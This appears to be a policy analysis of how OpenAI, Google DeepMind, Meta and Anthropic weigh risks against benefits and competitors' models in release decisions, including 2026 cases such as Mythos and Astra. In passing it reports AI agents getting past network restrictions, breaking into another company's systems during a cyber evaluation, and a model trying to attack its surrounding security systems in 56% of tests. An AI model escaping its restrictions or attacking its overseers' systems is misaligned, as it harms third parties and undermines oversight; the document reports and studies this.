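| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Higher levels, and their "costs to innovation", are probably not warranted |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | 2+ | Slower harm and social defences count against measures with "substantial costs to innovation" |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | Stolen parameters matter less without the surrounding systems, which counts against costlier security |
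| Fully automate a team of AI researchers | 4 | Strong security is worth having despite "substantial innovation costs" |

The fifth threshold, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, also has level 2+. Google DeepMind justifies that level by citing the abilities of likely thieves and doesn't mention innovation.

These explanations are unusually candid. Google DeepMind set a safety requirement lower than it might have because a stricter one would slow its work, then decided that one danger was serious enough to justify the slowdown. But it doesn't estimate how large the slowdown would be. Readers can't tell whether level 4 would delay a cyber-capable model by a week or a year, so they can't judge whether Google DeepMind gave up a lot of safety for a little speed.

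Readers also cannot tell who made the comparison. The framework assigns release decisions to "the appropriate governance function" and describes the company's governance in a single paragraph. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall but finds this new section thin, and notes that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

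### Meta's promise to weigh both

Meta (2025) went further than either rival in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which sorted models into critical, high and moderate risk bands. Meta said it would stop developing a critical-risk model that it couldn't make safer, and would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. For any model below the critical band, Meta would "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release it.

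Meta's approach comes close to the combined rule described earlier, in which a developer refuses any risk above a ceiling and weighs benefits only below it. Since Meta wouldn't release a high-risk model, benefits, however large, could affect a release only when Meta already considered the catastrophic risk moderate.

Meta didn't explain how it would weigh benefits against risks. It referred readers to a Section 4.4, but in AGORA's unofficial copy the discussion of benefits is in Section 4.3 and no Section 4.4 follows it. Most of that discussion gives fair reasons why benefits are hard to measure. They emerge gradually and often on a different timescale from the risks, the value of scientific research is hard to quantify, and even when a gain in revenue is known, it's unclear how much society should care about it. When Meta described the release decision, it said leaders would read an assessment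 of residual risk but mentioned no assessment of benefits.

Meta's announcement of the framework, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, was more specific about benefits. It listed free access to expensive technology, more competition, economic growth, and American leadership in innovation and national security. These are arguments for publishing AI models openly, as Meta was then doing. They would apply about equally to any capable model, so they can't help much in deciding whether to release a particular one.

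In April 2026 Meta replaced its earlier document with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and dropped the sentence about taking both risks and benefits into account. It kept the section on benefits almost word for word, including its belief in "considering both benefits and risks". But the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk now approves a release on the basis of residual risk. Staff note a model's anticipated benefits only at the planning stage, as one of several features they use to find comparable models.

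Meta commits in the new framework to justifying its revisions and recording them in a change log. The log lists the key changes but leaves out the removal of this sentence, which was the only promise by any of the three companies to weigh benefits in ordinary release decisions. Meta may never have used the sentence, or may have thought the section on benefits made it redundant, but it gave no explanation.

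The log does record changes to the action attached to each band, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is much smaller than the labels suggest, because in 2025 Meta could also go ahead once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta also broadened its main test for a dangerous model, from one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to one that would "substantially contribute" to it. Even so, the default moved from holding back towards going ahead with protections. Meta doesn't give a reason, though an obvious possibility is that it wanted to keep the benefits of capable models.

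Meta also writes, in a note beside the lowest band, that final deployment decisions "may also consider additional factors beyond those covered in this Framework". Those factors could include benefits, such as help for doctors, but also commercial concerns, such as a rival's launch date or the next quarter's revenue.

Meta handles cyber capabilities better. A model that finds security holes helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. When a model crosses Meta's threshold for these skills, the company commits to studying how it would affect each group, given their funding, skill and motivation. Meta will also consider giving special access to defenders, such as large software companies and widely used open-source projects. This process identifies who would benefit and compares more than one way of releasing the model, so it meets most of the requirements in the first and fourth items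 of a complete record.

Some benefits, such as better cyber defence, are reductions in risk. For example, if attackers used a new model to carry out four extra serious attacks a year and defenders used it to prevent six, the developer could count four attacks against a limit on attacks made with the model, or a net fall of two against a limit on all serious attacks. Either limit is reasonable, but the developer has to choose one and avoid counting the six prevented attacks both as a reduction in risk and as a separate benefit. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument when it cites automated cyber-defence as a reason for not demanding stronger security, again without an estimate.

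In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promises reports that give "the rationale behind our deployment decisions". Its framework requires a separate rationale for each risk domain, such as cybersecurity, so Meta could comply by discussing only risks, though it may disclose more.

### The wording compared

| Framework | Test for release | Words on benefits | Part that benefits play |
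|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | "sufficiently minimize" the risk | "safely unlock the beneficial uses" | The purpose of safeguards, with no place in the test |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" | "balancing safety with innovation" | Part of judging safeguards, and an exception for open release |
| Meta, 2025 | "Do not release" at high risk | "both potential risks and benefits" | Weighed below the critical band, by no stated method |
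| Meta, 2026 | Reduce risk to "moderate or lower" | "considering both benefits and risks" | A general belief, with no step in the decision |

Amazon, Microsoft and all the other members of the Frontier Model Forum also have frameworks. The phrases quoted earlier from Microsoft's and Amazon's release tests refer only to risk.

None of the companies in the table says how much weight it gives to benefits, in numbers or in words. None states whether a model that saved 1,000 lives a year could carry more risk than one that wrote advertisements. OpenAI's test suggests that it could not. Under Google DeepMind's, the answer depends on what the company means by "proportionate".

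### Why a developer might leave benefits out

OpenAI doesn't explain why its test leaves out benefits, but there is a good case for omitting them. The people who estimate a model's benefits usually work for the company that will sell it, and many have spent months building it, so they can overestimate what it will do without being dishonest. Benefits are also easy to exaggerate because the largest ones lie in the future, and nobody can yet show that they won't happen.

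The invented model from earlier would save 100 lives a year and cause 8 expected deaths. With a weight of 20 on harm, those deaths count as 160, so the developer holds the model back. If a more optimistic analyst then raises the estimate of lives saved to 170, the developer releases the model, although it is no safer. Under a fixed limit of 5 in 10,000, the higher estimate would make no difference. To get the model released, someone would have to argue the estimated risk down from 8 in 10,000 to 5, and the company's testers would be in a good position to object.

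A limit also lets safety staff do their job without having to argue about the product's value. OpenAI's advisory group can report that a filter fails too often without first proving that the failure matters more than a new malaria treatment. Nate Soares's panels of actuaries would have separated risk from benefit in a similar way. A limit also gives some protection to people who would bear the risk without receiving the benefit, since no gain to others can justify exceeding it.

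This defence depends on a definite limit. A number, a published test result or a clearly described condition is hard to reinterpret, but an executive who would have overstated the benefits can read "sufficiently" or "acceptable" loosely instead. Even with a fixed limit, developers may still be tempted to underestimate the risk. A developer that omits benefits and also declines to define its limit gets little of the protection that a hard limit offers, and its readers can't see the benefits it had in mind.

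### Where the weighing goes instead

A developer that sets a definite limit on risk still weighs benefits against risks, because any limit above zero allows some danger. It does so when it writes the limit, often long before the public release.

Meta's new framework gives illustrative criteria for externally releasing a model above its lowest risk band. These include refusing or safely answering at least 80% of requests in BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for making biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore meet both criteria while giving unsafe answers to one in five plain requests and three in five of those using the tricks.

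Meta doesn't explain why it chose 80% rather than 60% or 99%. A higher figure would presumably make the model refuse more harmless questions from biologists. Meta mentions the benefits of giving trusted researchers fuller access to its models' chemical and biological abilities, and it also wants to avoid "over-blocking" in cybersecurity. The company probably considered the drawbacks for legitimate users when it set the figure, as Google DeepMind did with its security levels. But once the figure is set, a company can report a pass without mentioning those users or the attackers who would get an answer.

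Choosing which harms to cover involves the same kind of judgement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it involves thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get enough attention. A lower threshold would bring more models under the strict rules and delay some useful ones, which OpenAI may or may not have considered. In 2025 it also removed persuasion from the framework, partly because the risk didn't fit that definition. OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies, so a model's ability to persuade can no longer delay its release under the framework.

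Companies revise these limits often. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and OpenAI reviews its own at least once a year. Regular revision is sensible while the science is still developing, but it weakens the claim that a limit protects against motivated reasoning. At OpenAI, the leaders who approve releases also have the final say on changes to the framework. If a promising model fails the test, they can follow the rule for that model and loosen it before the next one. A reader who checks each release against the version in force at the time would find no violation.

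A developer could answer this objection by estimating benefits only when it sets or changes a risk limit, rather than at every release, and publishing how it weighed them against the risks. For example, it might say it accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million because the stricter limit would delay most of its models by a year. Readers would then know that the company considers getting those models a year earlier worth an extra yearly risk of 9 in a million, and could argue that the extra risk is too high.

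## How competitors' models change the calculation

The hypothetical model from earlier would exceed a limit of 5 in 10,000 a year if the limit applied to absolute risk (8 in 10,000), but not if it applied to marginal risk (2 in 10,000). OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules on when a competitor's model may affect their own decisions.

### The argument from marginal risk

The argument for using the smaller figure goes like this:

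1. A rival already offers a model with the dangerous ability.
2. Most attackers who can't use the new model will use the rival's instead.
3. Withholding the new model therefore prevents a risk of 2 in 10,000, not 8.
4. Withholding it also gives up whatever benefits no other model supplies.
5. If those benefits outweigh the smaller risk, the developer should release the model.

The argument that a release adds little risk because competitors offer similar models is usually weakest in its claim that attackers could use a rival's model instead. The rival's model may have the same ability but better filters. Even if the filters are equally good, a second model gives attackers another chance. Suppose each model gives a usable answer to 10% of dangerous requests, and the filters fail independently. An attacker with both models gets a usable answer to 19% of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so the second release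 nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success. Real filters probably fail on some of the same requests, which would make the increase smaller.

The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall the model or repair its filters. A rival that runs its model on its own servers could fix the filters next week, which would raise the new model's marginal risk towards 8 in 10,000.

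### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose five developers follow a rule that a release may add at most 0.05% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each releases a model that adds 0.04%. All five comply, but together they add 0.2% a year, four times the limit for a single release. Over ten years, that adds about 2% to the chance of a catastrophe. The next five models start from the new baseline, and each may add up to another 0.05%.

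Marginal risks can also add up to less than the total risk. Suppose two companies' models together pose a risk of 8 in 10,000, and anyone who could carry out an attack with one model could do it with the other. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because withdrawing its model alone would prevent nothing, but withdrawing both would eliminate the whole risk.

A limit on the industry's total risk would deal with both problems. In the example with five developers, a total limit of 0.05% would leave each of them 0.01%. But no company can impose a share on its rivals or stop them from exceeding it, even if it keeps to its own.

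### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability, which in practice means lowering them, if another developer builds or releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that claim.

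Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause allows this, but its conditions considerably limit when the company could do so.

How much they narrow it depends on the word "meaningfully", which OpenAI doesn't define. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weak by itself. If the rival's safeguards stop 30% of attacks and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 35% and still meet the requirement, though it would let through 13 times as many attacks as before. A third company with the same clause could then lower its rate to 31%. Only a strict reading of the condition on overall risk would stop developers from lowering their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

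Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders, but OpenAI can take rivals into account without saying so publicly. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" in ordinary cases, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose how much this affected its decision.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline when it classifies capabilities. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so it doesn't drop out of that level because rivals' models have caught up. However, OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are adequate partly against a baseline that changes over time.

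The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework has no similar exception in its rules for accepting risk.

The Google DeepMind rules described earlier include no comparable procedure, though the company also takes other public models into account. Read literally, Meta's old "uniquely enable" test no longer applies once two companies offer the same ability. Its replacement, "substantially contribute", depends much less on what rivals have released.

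### Anthropic's move away from a limit that ignores competitors

Under its policy before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an exception to this promise through the policy's versions. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

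Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements for future models, which it could relax if competitors were careless. Under its 2026 policy, it starts with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

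The new policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower given the risks other systems "unavoidably" pose. If Anthropic judges the absolute risk across the industry to be high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with competitors'
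- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An argument that plays only a minor role requires the four analyses but not the extra approval. The extra approval is a real check, but Anthropic doesn't define "high" or "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether a decision they made with the chief executive needs further approval.

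An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
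| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

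Anthropic's two commitments to delay don't apply if even one careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic doesn't know enough about its competitors, which it expects to happen often. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but outsiders can't hold it to that statement of intent.

The appendix became more relevant when Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold, because the first commitment covers a model Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as one it already has. Anthropic's next Risk Report would be a natural place to explain which of these situations, if any, it thinks it is in.

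### Whether Anthropic was right to change

Anthropic's main defence is that one company can't control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

Whether Anthropic's participation makes the world safer depends on how much risk its own models add and how much its influence reduces the risk from competitors' models. Suppose a rival's model carries a yearly risk of 8 in 10,000 and Anthropic's adds 2 in 10,000. If Anthropic's example and lobbying lead the rival to adopt safeguards that remove 3 in 10,000, the total is 7 in 10,000, which is lower than the 8 in 10,000 the world would face without Anthropic. If its influence removes only 1 in 10,000, the total is 9 in 10,000, and the world would be safer if Anthropic had stopped.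 The policy doesn't estimate either quantity.

Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that could have prompted action on the collective problem. They think a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending deployment won't get the same reaction. But a company that stops on disputed evidence may persuade nobody and lose its customers to rivals. When Anthropic announced the change, it said its evidence on biological weapons was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

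Some of Anthropic's old requirements may also have been impossible for it to meet alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said it would likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

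The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that dropping the implied promise to pause is its biggest change, and he thinks sufficient regulation doesn't look likely.

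They reply that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Neither promise would require it to stop while others continued, so the collective problem doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't made them.

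The most personal complaint comes from people who had relied on the pledge, many of whom understood it as binding despite the exception. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct them. The exception was in the published text, which is a fair defence, but it was in a footnote, and a company that benefits from a reputation for caution has some duty to make clear how far its promise goes. These people now have less reason to trust the new commitments, which leave more to Anthropic's judgement.

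Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They argue that keeping the pledge and using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its marginal risk was small when it wasn't. The new policy reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it, because the marginal-risk clause lets Anthropic make the same claim. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

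Later in 2026, two companies paused on their own. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past its network restrictions in September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had acted without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards. Anthropic then introduced its own six-week delay. These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible, but they are too short to test what would happen if a company stopped for a year.

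### What would make the argument checkable

A developer that relies on marginal risk makes claims about other companies as well as itself. The table lists what the developer would have to publish for outsiders to check those claims, and how much of that the two clauses require.

| Claim | What outsiders need | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model has the ability | Results for both models on the same tests | OpenAI must confirm it, but needn't publish the results | Publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities |
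| The rival's safeguards are weaker | Results of the same attacks on both | Share information to validate the claim | Publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards |
| The release adds little risk | Absolute and marginal estimates, with ranges | OpenAI's own judgement | Explain how the comparison affected the assessment |
| Withholding would give up benefits | Benefits that no rival supplies | Nothing | An analysis of benefits, with no figures required |
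| Lower safeguards are temporary | A condition for restoring them | Nothing | Nothing specific, though a new report is due every three to six months |

Anthropic's clause calls for more, but the company can redact its Risk Reports, and information about competitors is an obvious thing to redact. A developer could avoid some of that secrecy by having an outside tester run the same tests on its own model and the competitor's and publish the results.

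Comparing unreleased models is harder. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has proposed common standards so that companies that put safety first don't lose out. It suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also doesn't measure safeguards, which matter as much to marginal risk as capability does.

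Neither company appears to have invoked its clause openly. Anthropic's clause applies only when risk across the industry is high, and its February report rated all its priority risks low or very low. Anthropic's concern is that a careful developer would pause while others went ahead without strong safeguards, a situation its policy still described in July 2026 as having "not yet arisen". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, as requiring stronger rather than weaker safeguards. But OpenAI's advisory group can consider the baseline risk from rivals in any decision, so competitors' models may have influenced its releases even without an announcement.

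## What developers published about their release decisions in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with models more capable than any they had sold before. Anthropic limited one model to organisations that defend software, did not release another and postponed training a third. OpenAI released a model it had rated at the higher of its two capability levels, and shelved the next version.

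### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in 2026, Anthropic's tests showed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Software companies could use this ability to repair their products, but criminals could also use it to break into them. Anthropic gave access only to a few partners that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, explains the decision in a few paragraphs. A footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

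The policy's risk ratings would have allowed a general release. Anthropic updated them for sabotage, automated research, and known and novel weapons, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Those ratings don't cover cyberattacks, the risk that led Anthropic to decide against a general release. Anthropic describes the policy as its way to "make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs", but it made this decision, one of its clearest trade-offs between benefit and harm, outside the policy.

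Anthropic's leaders acted on a danger that the ratings left out, which is a good argument for letting companies go beyond their own rules. It is also a warning about relying on those rules, because leaders under more commercial pressure could apparently have sold the model to everyone and still complied.

Anthropic's account of its decision at least partly covers several of the seven items. Anthropic considered two options and assessed one risk of the option it rejected, general release. It judged that the danger from novel weapons would stay low even then, "with substantial uncertainty". It also identified who would benefit. But the main benefit of a restricted release is a head start for defenders, and its value depends on how soon attackers get a similar model elsewhere. If a rival releases one after three months, the partners have three months to make repairs. Anthropic's account doesn't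 estimate how long the head start would last.

Anthropic is also vague about who decided on the restriction, writing only that "we decided". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the risk ratings, but those ratings didn't determine the restriction.

Anthropic was more open about its doubts. Many of its most concrete tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied more on trends and on reports from its own staff. It was less confident than it had been with any earlier model that automated research didn't yet pose the risk described in its policy. Late in the evaluation, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

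Limiting customer access did little about the risks from the model's use inside Anthropic. After a 24-hour review of whether an early version might damage internal systems, staff began using it widely on 24 February, six weeks before the system card appeared. In a separate assessment of sabotage risk, Anthropic reports that it used the model heavily for coding and generating data. It rated the risk very low, but higher than for previous models.

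Anthropic also uses the word "release" inconsistently. In the system card, it writes that it decided to release the model to partners, but a footnote reads "the model has not been released". This matters because the company's policy requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company treated the April launch as a public deployment and missed the policy's deadline. A policy that imposes requirements on releases should specify whether giving a few partners access counts as a release.

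In June, Anthropic made a successor more widely available by offering the same underlying model in two forms, according to the model's system card. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. In April, the company had written that it was still developing the safeguards needed for general release. This was a condition for changing its decision, but it was too vague for an outsider to check.

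Anthropic did not disclose what it lost by waiting until October, when Amodei wrote on social media that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, quotes the post. That estimate belongs in a record of the decision, and readers would have found it more useful in April.

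### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework had a much more visible effect on Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation.

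By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. A model reaches that level if, without close human direction, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file.

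OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible cyber tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

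These are large improvements, but they don't show that Astra carries less risk than its predecessor. Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests, about a fifth of the earlier model's 41%. If each of its answers is five times as useful to an attacker as the earlier model's, the risk is about the same. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so fewer attacks should succeed than the 8.5% suggests. *Path to Astra* doesn't report how often attacks succeed against all these protections together, which is the figure readers would most want.

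A count of zero should also be reported with a margin of error. If OpenAI ran 100 tests and Astra behaved well in all of them, its true rate of bad behavior could still be about 3%. Even a much lower rate would matter for a widely used model, because customers may give it millions of tasks.

OpenAI disclosed that it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and to interrupt some legitimate work, including cyber defence and tasks unrelated to security. It planned to allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of testers and later for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Its formal test for release doesn't mention benefits, but this arrangement takes them into account by giving defenders abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. OpenAI doesn't explain how much lost defensive work it would accept to stop one attack.

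The framework clearly caused the delay. Its role in the release is harder to judge, because the 2025 text didn't specify which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. *Path to Astra* is somewhat more specific. It requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model for the most serious attacks, and to quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. But OpenAI published this standard alongside its finding that Astra met it, and readers can't tell whether the company wrote the standard before it saw the results. They also can't tell who decided to release the model, whether anyone objected, or what would lead OpenAI to withdraw it.

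Even so, OpenAI published these reasons before the release, promised more detail in a system card and named the rule it was applying. Reasons given in advance are better evidence of how a company decided than an account written after customers complain.

### Two models kept back

The only reason OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, in its November post on managing frontier risk, was that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This suggests that OpenAI held the model back because of its release rules and not just for commercial reasons.

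A fuller explanation would have been unusually valuable, because knowing why a company held back a model helps readers estimate a limit it hasn't stated. Suppose OpenAI had approved Astra, which refused 91.5% of the trick requests, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which refused 85% (an invented figure). If the models were equally capable and no other test affected the decision, readers could infer that OpenAI's standard lay between those figures. A few more decisions would narrow the range. Readers can't make this comparison if a company publishes test results only for the models it releases.

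Anthropic's Model 2 is a less clear case. In August the company disclosed that it had no plans to release this internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Axios also reports that Anthropic wasn't broadly slowing its development work. The public probably learned about Model 2 only because Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports to cover some internal models.

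It is unclear whether Anthropic kept Model 2 off the market for safety reasons. Its risk ratings don't explain the decision by themselves, because it still rated the most serious risks low and had judged in February that benefits justified a low risk from novel weapons. A company might also keep a model internal because it costs too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready, and a company that says it has no plans to release a model can still change those plans.

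Keeping a model internal reduces the chance that a customer will misuse it. But two of Anthropic's four main risks, sabotage and automated research, can arise when its own staff use the model. For those risks, a complete record would have to include why Anthropic allowed internal use, what it allowed the model to do, and what would lead Anthropic to end that use.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. He explained that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company's main aims were to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

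Anthropic also said how it was using the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures show effort and probably some progress, but the number of issues fixed doesn't show how many remain or whether a skilled thief could still steal the model weights.

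Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports two decisions from one essay. Anthropic would delay training its next model while continuing smaller-scale research, and it would postpone the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Outsiders can't tell when the postponement should end without knowing which models it covers and how good detection has to be.

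Amodei presents these measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes. The Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to delay in some situations, but one of those commitments applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests he didn't think Anthropic's lead was large enough for that commitment to apply. The delay therefore looks like another judgement Anthropic made outside the policy.

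That remark is also the closest he comes to saying what Anthropic loses by the delay. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is almost half of its lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the company's setbacks in launching models "costly delays". Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which carries an Associated Press report. But Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise is poor evidence of what the delay cost.

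Outsiders cannot easily check that Anthropic's delay happened. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one.

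The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's prospectus for investors, dated 26 October, five weeks before the essay. According to Tech Trenches, it disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that the company postponed something.

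The condition for resuming is weaker, because Anthropic decides for itself whether its progress by January is satisfactory. Amodei also promises more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can do this, or why he would recognise it if it couldn't. The promise would be more informative if Amodei named a test result or an event that would change his mind.

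### The five decisions compared

The table covers the explanations described above.

| Decision | Main published reason | Items at least partly disclosed | Role of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview limited to defenders (April) | Its cyber abilities help attackers as well as defenders | Options, risk, benefits, baseline | None in the restriction, according to Anthropic |
| Model 2 kept internal (August) | The risk ratings alone don't explain it | Risk | Probably led to disclosure, with no clear role in the decision |
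| Astra released with restrictions (September) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Options, risk, benefits, rule, baseline | Required the delay, but left "sufficiently" to judgement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (explained in November) | More time needed to meet safety standards | Rule, in outline | Apparently decisive, by an unstated standard |
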